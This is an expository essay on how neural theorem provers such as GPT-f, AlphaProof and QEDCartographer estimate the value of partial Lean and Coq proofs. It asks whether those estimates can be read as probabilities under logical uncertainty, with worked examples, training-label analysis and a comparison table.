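# Learned estimates of provability as beliefs under logical uncertainty

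## Proof search, value estimates and logical uncertainty

Automated theorem provers are programs that find proofs of mathematical statements. Many current provers write their proofs in a formal language such as Lean, so that a separate program can check every step. During the search, some also compute a numerical estimate of how likely each unfinished part of the proof is to succeed, or of how much work it still needs. The statement being proved is already true or false, and the axioms usually determine which. So if the estimate is a probability at all, it expresses uncertainty about something that reasoning alone could settle. Statisticians and philosophers have written about this kind of uncertainty since at least 1950, mostly without provers in mind.

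### A proof in four commands

*HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux et al., 2022) shows what a formal proof looks like, using the fact that if n ≤ m, then n + k ≤ m + k for natural numbers n, m and k. This holds because adding the same amount to both sides keeps the order.

Lean first displays a proof state with one goal, n + k ≤ m + k, and the assumption n ≤ m, labelled h₀. A proof state consists of the goals that still need a proof and the assumptions available for each. The user, human or machine, changes it by issuing a tactic. According to the Lean reference manual, a tactic either fails or replaces a goal with a possibly empty list of new goals, called subgoals. Proofs of all the subgoals together make a proof of the original goal.

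| Tactic | Goals still open afterwards |
|---|---|
| (none yet) | n + k ≤ m + k |
| `induction k` | base case: n + 0 ≤ m + 0; induction step: n + (k + 1) ≤ m + (k + 1), assuming n + k ≤ m + k |
| `exact h₀` | the induction step |
| `rw nat.succ_le_succ_iff` | n + k ≤ m + k, assuming n + k ≤ m + k |
| `exact k_ih` | none |

The `induction` tactic replaces a claim about every k with two smaller claims. In the base case, k is 0 and adding 0 changes nothing, so the goal is the assumption h₀ and `exact h₀` closes it. The induction step assumes the statement for k and proves it for k + 1. The `rw` tactic rewrites the goal with a library theorem that removes the 1 from both sides, leaving the induction hypothesis. The example is in Lean 3, which is deprecated. The current version, Lean 4, has slightly different syntax, but its `induction` tactic splits a goal in the same way.

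Neither subgoal depends on the other, so a prover can work on them in either order or at the same time, and can give more effort to the harder one. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) also uses induction to illustrate this advantage.

Each tactic builds part of a proof term, a complete record of the argument in Lean's underlying logic. Lean's kernel is a small program that only checks these terms. A bug in a tactic should therefore produce an error message and never a false theorem, but only if the kernel actually checks the proof. Kripner and Straka used an interface to Lean that originally skipped the kernel check on individual tactic steps, and it accepted 12 incorrect proofs of benchmark problems that their prover found. They changed the interface and now check every finished proof again in Lean itself.

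### Where the value estimate enters

A program that starts from the first row of the table has to find the other rows itself. In a typical design, a language model proposes tactics and Lean runs them. Every tactic that does not fail leads to a new proof state, for which the model proposes more tactics. Kripner and Straka's prover, NanoProof, samples six tactics at a time. Even if each tactic left only one subgoal, ten rounds could produce about 60 million proof states.

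Many of those states are useless, and Lean gives no warning. Suppose the model proposes `cases k` where the proof above has `induction k`. This tactic also separates k = 0 from k + 1, but it supplies no induction hypothesis, so cancelling the 1 from both sides just brings back the original goal. The command `clear h₀` is worse because it deletes the assumption n ≤ m. Lean accepts the command, but the remaining goal is false (for example, when n = 1 and m = 0), so that branch cannot be completed. As Lample and colleagues point out, a weak move in chess need not lose the game, whereas tactics often produce subgoals that cannot be proved and that take up much of the search.

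A prover can catch circular steps fairly easily by comparing goals. NanoProof discards any tactic that leads back to a goal already on the path above it, which removed 18% of otherwise valid tactics in a representative run. It is much harder to tell that a new goal is false, or that it is true but a long way from a proof.

The prover also has a limited budget of steps, verifier calls, time or money. If a search ends without a proof, the statement may be false or may just be out of reach within that budget. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports that extending the search of AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind prover, from two minutes to twelve hours on one of Google's AI chips raised the share of problems solved by more than 10 percentage points, both on past olympiad problems and on problems from the Putnam university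 competition. The two-minute search had therefore failed on some true statements that AlphaProof could prove with more time.

A value estimate is a score for a proof state that the prover uses to allocate its search budget. In Lample and colleagues' prover, the score comes from a neural network they call the critic, which outputs a number between 0 and 1 representing "how likely a goal is to be solved". Suppose the search has just applied `induction k`, and the critic returns 0.9 for the base case and 0.6 for the induction step (the figures are invented). The proof needs both, so the prover multiplies the scores and gives `induction k` a value of 0.54. If `cases k` leads to subgoals with scores of 0.9 and 0.2, it gets 0.18, and later rounds will tend to favour the induction. Once `exact h₀` closes the base case, that case's score becomes 1 and the product rises to 0.6. A state where every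 sampled tactic has failed gets 0, although those failures do not refute the goal. The prover averages these products over repeated visits and combines the average with the language model's initial preference for each tactic, giving the average more weight as visits accumulate.

The critic's scores do seem to help. Lample and colleagues also ran their system with a constant 0.5 in place of the scores. The share of theorems proved fell from 57.4% to 52.2% on held-out theorems in Metamath, another formal proof language, and from 78.1% to 65.6% on a set of mathematical identities. The missing scores may not account for the whole drop, because the critic shares its weights with the tactic model and switching it off also removed part of the training. However, Kripner and Straka mention BFS-Prover, whose developers argue that with a large enough tactic model, a simple search without a critic can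 outperform more elaborate tree search.

Other value estimates do not look like probabilities. AlphaProof's network estimates a return that loses one point per tactic along the longest branch of the remaining proof. For the proof in the table the return is −3, from the induction, the rewrite and the final `exact`; the single step that closes the base case is on a shorter branch and does not count. In *LEVER* (Jain, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a language model predicts the cost of finishing an open goal, from about 1.6 cents to 51 cents. In *VERITAS* (2026), by contrast, the critic is a language model prompted directly for the probability that a partial proof can be completed in a few more steps. The prompt tells it to answer 0 if the remaining goal is false, and to give a low value if the goal is no simpler than the original theorem. The same number therefore covers both falsity and lack of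 progress, although the `cases k` branch above shows that one can occur without the other.

### Why ordinary probability has no room for this

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways of being unsure what a computer will output. A person may not know the input, for example because it depends on a coin toss they did not see. Or they may know the program and its input but not have worked out the result, for example whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is even. Thinking alone can resolve only the second kind of uncertainty. This second kind, about what follows from things already known, is called logical uncertainty.

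An ordinary computer can calculate the 87,653rd digit of pi almost instantly, but the 10^100th digit is far beyond anyone's computing resources. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Yuan (2016) asks what that digit is and gives each of the ten possibilities a probability of about 1/10, as most people probably would. The digit isn't random, and when Yuan wrote, nobody had proved that the digits of pi are evenly distributed in the long run. Even so, 1/10 seems a sensible estimate, and far more sensible than being 99% sure that the digit is 7.

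The standard laws of probability do not permit it. One of them is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose that the digit is in fact a 7, and let φ be the statement that it is. Then φ follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. This gives

P(φ) ≥ P(1 + 1 = 2) = 1.

The same argument applies to anything provable, and anything refutable gets probability 0. A reasoner who obeys the laws exactly must therefore be certain of the right digit without having computed it. Philosophers call this property logical omniscience. As Yuan explains, the only mathematical statements such a reasoner can be unsure about are those that the axioms leave open. The digit is not one of these, because a long enough calculation would settle it.

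In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage illustrated the problem with a bet. To comply with the theory, a person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi must first compute it, even if the computation costs more than the prize.

In the small Lean proof, the goal n + k ≤ m + k has probability 1 in the first row of the table, before any tactic has been applied, and so do both of its subgoals. The goal that `clear h₀` leaves behind, read as a claim about all n, m and k, has probability 0. A critic that returned these values would let a prover avoid every false branch, but it would not help the prover avoid `cases k`, because the goals on that branch are also true and have probability 1. A search therefore also needs an estimate of how far away the proof is, even if the critic correctly identifies every provable goal.

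### Probabilities that change through thought

Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of the problem to at least a 1950 book by the statistician I. J. Good. In "Dynamic Probability, Computer Chess, and the Measurement of Knowledge" (1977), Good used the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that can change through thinking, without new observations.

Prime numbers give a simple example. Yuan suggests that before anyone has tried to divide a very large number N, a reasonable probability that it is prime is about 1/ln N. For a number near 10^100, that is roughly 1 in 230. If the last digit shows that N is odd, the probability doubles to about 1 in 115. If adding up the digits then shows that N is not divisible by 3, the probability rises to about 1 in 77. The probability changes only because more calculation has been done, since N was prime or composite all along.

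Good illustrated the idea with chess. The rules determine whether a position is a win, a draw or a loss under best play, so a reasoner with unlimited time would again have no uncertainty. A program with limited time analyses a few moves ahead, then applies an evaluation function, a formula that scores the position at the end of each line. If the program looks further ahead, its assessment of the starting position may change even though no piece has moved. If the assessment is read as an estimate of the chances of winning, it behaves as a dynamic probability should.

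But a score of one and a half pawns can be read as a probability only after someone has compared such scores with results. It is also unclear whether that probability concerns the result under perfect play or the result these particular players will reach. Similar doubts arise for provers, since AlphaProof and Lample and colleagues' system both take their search methods from AlphaZero, a program for chess, shogi and Go that evaluates positions with a neural network.

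One standard for judging probabilities is calibration, which means that they match observed frequencies, so about 70% of the cases rated 0.7 turn out as predicted. Calibration is a property of many cases, so a single success or failure is very weak evidence about it.

Probabilities assigned to a set of statements are coherent if they obey the laws of probability and respect the logical relations between the statements. For instance, the claims that a program outputs 0 and that it outputs 1 on the same input cannot both have probability 0.8. Full coherence requires logical omniscience, so a limited reasoner can at best approximate it. Logical induction, proposed by Garrabrant and colleagues, is one attempt to define a suitable approximation.

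A search can work without either property. The simplest kind, best-first search, always works next on the open proof state with the highest score, so only the order of the scores matters. Halving every score would leave the search unchanged, even if it made calibrated scores uncalibrated. A prover that multiplies and averages its scores is more sensitive to their size, but its developers still judge it mainly by how many theorems it proves. A critic's success in helping a prover find proofs is therefore weak evidence that its scores can serve as beliefs.

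## What value estimates are trained to predict

Whether a critic's scores could serve as beliefs depends first on what its developers trained it to predict. They train the network on labeled examples, such as goals labeled 1 if the prover proved them and 0 if it did not. They also choose a loss, a formula for how far an output is from the label, and adjust the network to make the average loss small.

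Suppose that a network cannot tell 100 goals apart, and that the prover proved 70 of them. The network must then give all 100 the same output q. If the loss is the squared error, its average is

0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q²,

which is smallest at q = 0.7. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, charges −ln q for a label of 1 and −ln(1 − q) for a label of 0, and it has its minimum at 0.7 too. Not every loss behaves like this. The average absolute error is 0.7 − 0.4q, so the best output would be 1. With squared error or cross-entropy, training pushes the output towards the frequency of the label among similar examples, so the output can at least approximate a probability. But it is the probability of whatever the label records, in whatever sample of goals the developers collected.

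A score between 0 and 1 may also be unrelated to outcomes. Before its developers switched to a learned value, the prover in *Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving* (2018) by default gave an unfinished proof a value of 0.95 to the power of the number of open goals, which is 0.90 for two goals and 0.60 for ten. The developers chose 0.95 because it worked best among the constants they tried, so the 0.60 did not estimate that 60% of such proofs would succeed.

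### Success or failure

The simplest label records whether the prover proved the goal. Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, used it for GPT-f, an OpenAI prover for Metamath. They first ran the prover without a value estimate, choosing goals by the probability its language model gave to the tactics leading to them. They then wrote each goal the search had visited as a line of text ending with the word OUTCOME and a letter, "P" if the prover had proved the goal and "N" if not. They trained the same language model to complete these lines. The value estimate is the probability that the model assigns to "P" as the next token.

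This design needs no separate output for values. Because language models train on cross-entropy, the argument above applies, and a well-trained model should give "P" a probability close to its frequency among similar goals in the training data.

Polu and Sutskever repeated the cycle of searching, marking and retraining. After two rounds, their 700-million-parameter model proved 47.2% of a held-out set of theorems, up from 42.6%. When they added the new proofs to the training data for tactics but used no value function, the model reached only 43.2%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the value estimates.

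Gauthier (2021), in *Learned Provability Likelihood for Tactical Search*, added a similar estimate to TacticToe, a prover for the proof assistant HOL4. TacticToe had previously given every new goal a value of 1. To collect training data, TacticToe attempted 15,948 library theorems for 30 seconds each and proved 8,812 of them. Gauthier used only these successful searches, taking every proved goal as a positive example and every other goal as a negative one. Filtering left 34,021 positive and 154,388 negative examples, which Gauthier used to train a small neural network whose structure follows that of the formula.

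On goals outside its training set, the network was right 84.7% of the time. This is only slightly better than always answering "unproved", which would have been right about 82% of the time because about that share of the examples were negative. The effect on the prover was also small. TacticToe proved 8,913 theorems with the network, 101 more than without it, gaining 239 and losing 138.

### Provable goals with a negative label

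Many of these negative labels are wrong as claims about provability. In the Lean example, a prover might try a tactic that swaps the order of addition and turns the goal into k + n ≤ k + m. The new goal is just as provable as the original. But if the search completes the induction first, it stops and leaves the swapped goal open. Gauthier's rule then labels that goal negative, just as it does the false goal that `clear h₀` produces.

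The size of the resulting error depends on how likely the search is to prove a goal before it stops. Let p be the share of goals of some kind that are provable, and s the share of those provable goals that the search proves. Only a proof produces a positive label, so the frequency of positive labels is p × s.

If s were 0.5 for every kind of goal, all the estimates would be half as large as they should be, but their order would be right. In practice s must vary, since a search finds short proofs sooner than long ones. As an invented example, suppose one kind of goal is provable in 90% of cases but needs long proofs, so s is 0.2, and another is provable in 50% of cases and has short proofs, so s is 0.8. The frequencies of positive labels are then 0.18 and 0.40. A network that learns these frequencies perfectly will rank the second kind of goal above the first, even though the second is provable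 less often.

This may not matter much for guiding a search, and may even help, because a prover with a limited budget should usually try quick goals first. But the output is too low as an estimate of the probability that the goal is provable, and the error is largest for goals with long proofs.

Results for GPT-f give some idea of how common such labels are. The final model proved 42.9% of the validation theorems with two attempts per theorem and 56.5% with 32, so it could prove nearly a quarter of the theorems it had missed in two attempts. All of these theorems have proofs in the Metamath library, so an "N" on any of them is wrong about provability, even if it accurately records one failed search.

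The choice of training examples also shifts the estimates. Polu and Sutskever, like Gauthier, keep only one copy of a goal that comes up several times, and prefer a positive copy if there is one. A goal that the prover proved in one search out of ten therefore counts as a success, which raises the estimates for goals that recur often. Polu and Sutskever also add the goals from human-written proofs, all marked "P". Gauthier leaves out the 7,136 failed searches, so the network isn't trained on goals from the theorems that were hardest for TacticToe. Some of these choices partly offset the wrong negative labels, but there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel out.

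A more recent prover uses stricter criteria for negative labels. *Aristotle* (2025), Harmonic's report on the system of the same name, describes a search that can also try to prove the negation of a goal. Harmonic trains the value function on states that the prover has proved and on nearby states that it has disproved or that remain "unproven after significant effort". Only a disproof guarantees that a negative label is correct, but requiring significant effort should raise s for the remaining goals, and with it the share of negative labels that mark unprovable goals.

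Value estimates can also be too high. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) defines an idealised value as the probability of eventually producing a valid proof from the tactics so far. The paper offers this model as an interpretation, not as a trained network. In it, the value rises with each tactic that Lean accepts and falls to 0 at the first error. But Lean accepts `clear h₀`, which makes the goal unprovable, so the value rises when it should fall. The absence of errors therefore cannot replace a label that records how the attempt ended.

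### Steps remaining

Other critics estimate how long the rest of the proof is. In *HUNYUANPROVER*, Li, Du and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds of critic for a Lean prover at Tencent.

The success critic learns, using squared error, from labels of +1 for states that led to a complete proof and −1 for all others. If a share p of similar states succeeded, their average label is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so an output v corresponds to a probability of (v + 1)/2. An output of 0.4, for example, means 70%. However, squared error does not by itself keep the output between −1 and 1, and a value of 1.2 would not correspond to any probability.

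The distance critic predicts the number of steps left. The exact number is hard to predict for a complicated state, so the critic repeatedly halves the range of possible answers. If the scale ran from 1 to 8 and six steps remained, the correct answers would be "5 to 8", then "5 or 6", then "6". The real scale goes up to 64, and anything longer counts as 64. The search compares two states by their broadest ranges first and uses finer ones only to break ties.

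On the 244 test problems of miniF2F, a benchmark of mostly school-level and competition mathematics, search with the distance critic solved 167 problems. A search that ranked states by the average log-probability of the tactics, which measures how typical a tactic is and not whether it leads to a proof, solved 158. An earlier version of the prover solved 162 problems with the success critic and 160 with the distance critic. But the two critics ran with different search algorithms, so the difference is no evidence about which target works better.

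AlphaProof's value output also estimates length, as the negative of the number of tactics on the longest remaining branch. Hubert and colleagues represent this estimate as a probability distribution over 64 bins. Kripner and Straka do much the same in NanoProof, where a single network produces either a tactic or a value, depending on a marker at the end of its input. Suppose the network puts a probability of 0.5 on −2, 0.3 on −3 and 0.2 on −8. The value estimate is the weighted average, −3.5, even though a proof always has a whole number of tactics.

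The numbers on the bins are probabilities, and in the example the chance that eight tactics remain is 20%. They don't include the chance that the prover finds no proof. Hubert and colleagues discard failed attempts before training, so every length comes from a finished proof or disproof. If AlphaProof proves one kind of goal 95% of the time and another 5% of the time, and its proofs always take five tactics, then every training example from both kinds has the label −5, and the correct output for both is −5. NanoProof's training data from its own searches also contain only successful proofs.

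In half of its attempts during the main training phase, AlphaProof tries to disprove the statement by proving its negation. A successful disproof therefore trains the network to predict how far the negated goal was from a proof. It does not produce a low value for the false statement itself, which has no proof and therefore no correct proof length.

The supplement by Hubert and colleagues gives the training settings for these estimates. Before reinforcement learning, the value output learns from human-written proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. During reinforcement learning, 10% of the training examples come from Mathlib and the rest from AlphaProof's own proofs and disproofs. The value loss has a weight of 0.001, against 1 for the tactic loss, so the tactic loss probably has much more influence on the part of the network that both outputs share.

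AlphaProof's own proofs also come from a non-random sample of problems. A scheduler gives full weight to problems that are new or that AlphaProof solves only some of the time. Problems it has repeatedly failed to settle get a weight of 0.1, and those it proves every time get 0.001. The budget for an attempt starts at 250 rounds of search and grows by 17% with each recent failure, up to 16,000. The recorded proof lengths therefore come from searches with very different budgets, and a value of −10 doesn't indicate how much search it would take to find those ten tactics.

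During the search, AlphaProof converts the value V into a score that looks more like a probability:

Q = 0.99^(−V − 1).

One remaining tactic gives a score of 1, three give 0.98 and 64 give 0.53. The conversion puts the lengths on a scale from 0 to 1 that suits the search formula, but it adds no information. A score of 0.53 means the proof is long, which doesn't establish whether AlphaProof would find it about half the time.

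### Discounted progress

*QEDCartographer* (Sanchez-Stern, Varghese et al., 2025) puts the discount into the training target itself. Its prover works with the proof assistant Coq and learns partly by trial and error. If it were rewarded only for complete proofs, it would rarely be rewarded. Rewarding apparent progress is also risky. A prover rewarded for reaching simpler goals may learn to apply `exfalso`, which replaces any goal with False, a very simple goal that usually cannot be proved. If it is penalized for errors, it may repeat a tactic such as `simpl` that cannot fail but makes no progress.

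QEDCartographer instead aims for a value of 0.9 to the power of the number of steps left. One step gives 0.9 and five steps give 0.59. If a tactic leaves several goals, the prover multiplies their values, which adds up the steps: 0.9 × 0.59 = 0.53, or 0.9⁶. The training target for a goal s is

V′(s) = max over tactics a of 0.9 × (product of V(s′) over the goals s′ that a leaves open).

For example, suppose induction leaves a base case worth 0.9 and an induction step worth 0.59, and no other tactic does better. The product of the two values is 0.53, and multiplying by another 0.9 for the tactic itself gives the original goal a target of 0.48, which stands for seven steps. A tactic that closes the goal leaves no subgoals, and the product of no numbers is 1, so the target is 0.9 and the system needs no separate reward for finishing.

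These targets depend on the network's own current values, which can make training unstable. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues therefore start from the lengths of human-written proofs. They also keep mixing in the shortest proof length that a human or the prover has achieved so far for each goal. If every tactic the system proposes for a goal produces an error, they set the target to 0.

QEDCartographer used these values to prove 2,445 theorems from a large collection of Coq projects. Proverbot9001, an earlier prover that follows the most probable tactics without a value estimate, proved 2,259 under the same limit of 512 steps.

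The discount of 0.9 is a design choice, not a measured success rate. The resulting 0.59 would be the probability that all five remaining steps succeed if each had an independent 10% chance of going wrong. AlphaProof's formula, with its discount of 0.99, gives the same five-step proof a score of 0.96.

The target of 0 for dead ends makes the value harder still to interpret. Suppose the network cannot distinguish a group of goals, of which 66% have a one-step proof and the others are dead ends. The average target is 0.66 × 0.9, or about 0.59, exactly as for a goal that certainly takes five steps. More generally, a network that predicts the average target outputs

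(chance of a proof) × (average discount among the goals that have one),

and the product alone does not reveal either factor. For its search, QEDCartographer uses a logarithm to turn the value back into a number of steps. It would get five steps in both cases, and for the mixed group that is wrong for every single goal.

The narrow range of the training data is another limitation. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues kept only the 15,005 goals whose human proofs had three to five steps. Based on those proof lengths, the starting goals had values between 0.59 and 0.73. A value of 0.31, which corresponds to eleven steps, is far below that range.

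### Rankings

Some critics have no fixed scale. *Compile to Compress* (Li, Tian and Wang, 2026) uses language models that write a whole Lean proof at once. If Lean rejects the proof, the model can repair it using the error messages or start again. The attempts form a tree with the original problem at its root, and the search uses a value function's score for each node to choose where to continue.

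This function is trained on pairs of nodes. On a path that ends in a correct proof, each later attempt ranks above all the earlier ones. The root ranks above every attempt that is not on a successful path, so a low score relative to the root is a reason to start again rather than repair the attempt. As with unproved goals, stopping the search too early causes a problem, because an attempt that one more repair would have fixed still ranks below the root.

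Li, Tian and Wang follow the standard method for learning from preferences. In its usual form, the method turns the scores V(a) and V(b) of two nodes into a probability that a ranks above b,

1 / (1 + e^(−(V(a) − V(b)))),

and applies cross-entropy to the observed rankings. The result is a real probability, but it concerns which of two attempts ranks higher, and not whether either of them will lead to a proof. Since only the difference between the scores enters the formula, the scores 2, 1 and −1 have exactly the same loss as 5, 4 and 2. If one squeezed each score into the range from 0 to 1 with the same curve, the first set would become 0.88, 0.73 and 0.27 and the second 0.99, 0.98 and 0.88. The training data give no reason to choose one over the other.

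Applying a strictly increasing function to the scores does not change their order, so it does not change a best-first search. Suppose three kinds of proof state have success probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. Squaring these gives 0.81, 0.36 and 0.04, which keeps the order, but the kind now scored 0.36 still succeeds 60% of the time. Infinitely many sets of scores therefore give the correct ranking, and almost all of them are wrong as probabilities.

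The search in *Compile to Compress* uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. It picks the next node to work on at random, with probability proportional to e^V, where V is the node's score. In a tree of three nodes with scores of 2, 1 and −1, the chances of being picked are about 70%, 26% and 4%. These chances must add up to 100% over the whole tree, so adding another attempt lowers the chance of every existing one, even though none has become less promising.

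The value function did modestly better than choosing nodes uniformly at random. The comparison used PutnamBench, a set of 660 problems from the Putnam competition, with 256 attempts per problem. The value function raised the number of solved problems from 104 to 110 for a model with 32 billion parameters and from 21 to 25 for one with 8 billion.

### Numbers from a prompted language model

A developer can also skip this training and ask a general-purpose language model for a number. VERITAS prompts the model for a probability, while Jain and colleagues show the model 40 examples from earlier runs and have it choose one of seven cost ranges. The prompt's wording and any examples in it then determine what the number refers to.

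When GPT-f gives an estimate of 0.7, that number is the probability of the token "P" in a model that Polu and Sutskever trained on the results of the prover's own searches. A prompted model instead writes "0.7" as part of its answer, and it was not trained to make that number match how often this prover succeeds. The number may match the success rate anyway, since a capable model has been trained on a lot of mathematics and can reason about the goal before it answers, but we can only check this by comparing its estimates with outcomes.

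### Critics in current provers

Many of the strongest recent provers appear to work without a trained critic of the kind described here. Kripner and Straka count Seed-Prover and Goedel-Prover-V2 among the systems that treat proving mainly as text generation. These two solve 99.6% and 88.1% of the miniF2F test problems, compared with 50.8% for NanoProof, which uses far less computing power. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that recent provers sometimes replace explicit search with reasoning inside the model. Any judgement about which approach looks promising is then part of that reasoning, so there may be no numerical estimate to compare with outcomes.

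The latest systems also use language models as agents that call Lean and other tools. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition, and two other agents, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, solved all 12.

Some recent systems still use trained value functions. Aristotle used one when it solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and NanoProof and *Compile to Compress*, both from 2026, also use them. The value function is often no longer a separate network. Aristotle and NanoProof use one model for tactics and values, and AlphaProof has two outputs on a shared encoder. *Compile to Compress* keeps a separate value model, which starts as a copy of the prover.

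It is less clear whether a value network guides AlphaProof Nexus, a newer system from 2026. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a benchmark that includes open research problems, tests Nexus alongside a version of AlphaProof that relies on tree search alone. It describes the Nexus version as still in development, which does not settle the question.

Kripner and Straka consider it an open question whether search with small models can compete with large language models given the same amount of compute. The answer will probably affect how many future provers produce explicit value estimates. The estimates that past and current provers produce differ as follows.

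| System | Training target | Scale | Can the output be read as a probability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-f | whether a search proved the goal | 0 to 1 | yes, of a "P" label in the training data |
| TacticToe with Gauthier's network | whether a successful search proved the goal before it stopped | roughly 0 to 1 | perhaps of that label; too low for provability |
| HunyuanProver, success critic | whether the state led to a proof | roughly −1 to 1 | yes, after conversion to (v + 1)/2 |
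| HunyuanProver, distance critic | number of steps left | 1 to 64 | no |
| AlphaProof and NanoProof | tactics left on the longest branch of a finished proof | negative numbers, averaged over bins | only for the length, assuming that the prover finds a proof |
| QEDCartographer | 0.9 to the power of the steps left; 0 for dead ends | 0 to 1 | no, it mixes the chance of a proof with its length |
| *Compile to Compress* | which of two attempts ranks higher | any number | no; differences give the chance of ranking higher |
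| VERITAS | none; the prompt asks for a chance of success | 0 to 1 | in form, but only outcomes can confirm it |
| LEVER | none; the prompt asks for a cost or length | dollars or Lean tokens | no |

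## What the estimate refers to and when it counts as a belief

A value estimate of 0.7 for a Lean goal could be the probability of at least four different events:

1. The statement is true.
2. It has a proof from Lean's axioms.
3. It has a proof that fits within the budget.
4. This prover will find a proof within the budget.

Each event implies the ones above it, so the probabilities never increase down the list. They can differ greatly. A mathematician may be nearly certain that a conjecture is true but doubt that a particular program will prove it overnight. For critics trained on success and failure, such as GPT-f's, the labels mostly show whether the prover found a proof.

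Inferring that a statement is true from its Lean proof also requires Lean to be sound. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* reports that a project to verify Lean's kernel has led to the discovery and repair of one soundness bug, the kind of error that could let Lean accept a false statement. It also summarizes Carneiro's earlier proof that Lean's logic is consistent if ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is consistent together with axioms for certain very large infinite sets. If Lean's logic is consistent, a statement that Lean can refute has no proof in Lean.

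### Success probability and the optimal value

*Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works* (Sonoda, Akiyama and Uezato, 2026) exactly defines the two events that involve a budget. It treats proof search as a decision process, a standard model of sequential choices. The state x is the whole proof state plus any messages from Lean. At each step the prover chooses a tactic a, and Lean returns the next state F(x, a). Lean is deterministic in this model, so the same tactic in the same state always gives the same result. The prover succeeds if it reaches a state with no open goals within B calls to Lean.

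A policy is a rule for choosing tactics, and it may involve chance, as when a language model samples its output. The success probability V(x) is the chance that a given policy succeeds from x within the budget. Sonoda and colleagues call the average of V(x) over the problems a prover receives "statistical provability". The optimal value V*(x) is the highest success probability that any policy could achieve from x.

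V* has only two possible values. With no calls left, it is 1 if no goals are open and 0 otherwise. With t calls left and some goals still open,

V*(x, t) = max over tactics a of V*(F(x, a), t − 1).

V* is the largest of several zeros and ones, so it is itself 0 or 1. It is 1 if some sequence of at most B tactics completes the proof, even if nobody knows how to find that sequence, because one possible policy is to issue it. If no such sequence exists, no policy can succeed and V* is 0.

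Suppose a prover can use only `clear h₀` and the four commands from the opening Lean example. The shortest proof has four commands, so V* for the original goal is 1 with a budget of four and 0 with a budget of three. Suppose also that the prover picks its first command at random, `induction k` with probability 0.8 and `clear h₀` with probability 0.2, and makes no mistakes after that. With a budget of four, V is 0.8. Someone who knew every proof in mathematics would still give this prover an 80% chance of success, because its first command is random. They would estimate V* as 1, since an estimate of 0.8 for V* can only express ignorance about whether a four-command proof exists.

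If a prover always issues the tactic its model rates highest, or samples with a fixed random seed, V is also 0 or 1 for every goal, at least if the budget counts Lean calls and not seconds. A fractional estimate then expresses uncertainty about the output of a known program, which is one of Garrabrant and colleagues' examples of logical uncertainty.

For a prover that does sample at random, an estimate of 0.7 could mean that every attempt at the goal has a 70% chance of success, or that the prover always succeeds on 70% of similar goals and never on the rest. Repeated attempts can distinguish the two. Ten independent attempts would all fail about six times in a million in the first case and 30% of the time in the second.

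GPT-f's results suggest that theorems differ greatly in how hard they are for it to prove. It proved 42.9% of the validation theorems with two attempts at each, and 56.5% with 32. If the theorems had all been equally hard for it and the attempts independent, the first result would imply about a 24% chance of success per attempt, and 32 attempts would have proved more than 99.9% of the theorems.

The result about V* also requires the state description to include everything relevant to later steps. A network whose output did not depend on the assumption h₀ would give the same estimate for the original goal and for the false goal that remains after `clear h₀`. If its training examples contained equal numbers of both, its best estimate would be 0.5 for each, although their true values are 1 and 0.

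### From accurate values to successful proofs

How accurate do the estimates have to be? Sonoda and colleagues analyse a prover that estimates V* for the state each candidate tactic leads to, issues the tactic with the highest estimate and never goes back. Suppose every estimate is within ε of the true value. The estimate for the chosen tactic may be ε too high and the estimate for the best tactic ε too low, so one choice costs at most 2ε in success probability. These losses add up until the prover finishes or runs out of budget. If it takes L steps on average, then

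(success rate of the best possible prover) − (success rate of this prover) ≤ 2εL.

With an error of 0.01 and an average of 20 steps, the loss is at most 40 percentage points. The same error causes a smaller loss when proofs are short, which is part of Sonoda and colleagues' explanation of why splitting a theorem into useful lemmas helps.

The theorem assumes that one of the best tactics is among the candidates at every state where the prover has to choose. It also assumes that the training examples cover the states the prover visits, that states close together in the network's representation have similar values, and that each training label equals V* on average.

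The assumption about labels is very strict. Since V* is always 0 or 1, a label of 0 or 1 can have the right average only if it is never wrong. The labels would have to come from a search that finds a proof whenever one exists within the budget. In practice they come from the prover's own searches, so a goal with V* = 1 that the prover proves in 20% of its attempts gets an average label of 0.2. Sonoda and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are idealized, and they count any discrepancy as part of the error. But the error for this goal is then 0.8, which makes 2εL greater than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

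The simple form of the bound is also less informative than it seems, because the actual loss is zero whenever the bound guarantees anything. The bound guarantees something only if 2εL is less than 1, which requires ε to be below 0.5, since a proof takes at least one step. But if every error is below 0.5, every tactic that keeps a proof within reach scores above 0.5 and every other tactic scores below it, so the prover never chooses wrongly. The general version of the theorem is more informative because it allows a different error at each step. For instance, if the estimates are exact except for an error of 0.6 at one late step that only 10% of searches reach, the loss is at most 12 percentage points.

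A network that gave 0.51 to every state with a proof within the budget and 0.49 to every other state would therefore guide this prover perfectly, even though its scores would be badly wrong as probabilities.

### A hard theorem, a false statement and the continuum hypothesis

Examples help distinguish the four events. Suppose a theorem's shortest proof has 40 tactics, and a prover has a 90% chance of choosing correctly at each step and cannot recover from a mistake. With a large enough budget, its chance of finding the proof is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%.

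| Statement | True? | Has a proof? | Has one within the budget? | Chance that the prover finds one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40-tactic theorem, budget of 100 | yes | yes | yes | 1.5% |
| 40-tactic theorem, budget of 20 | yes | yes | no | 0 |
| false goal left by `clear h₀` | no | no | no | 0 |
| continuum hypothesis | disputed | no | no | 0 |

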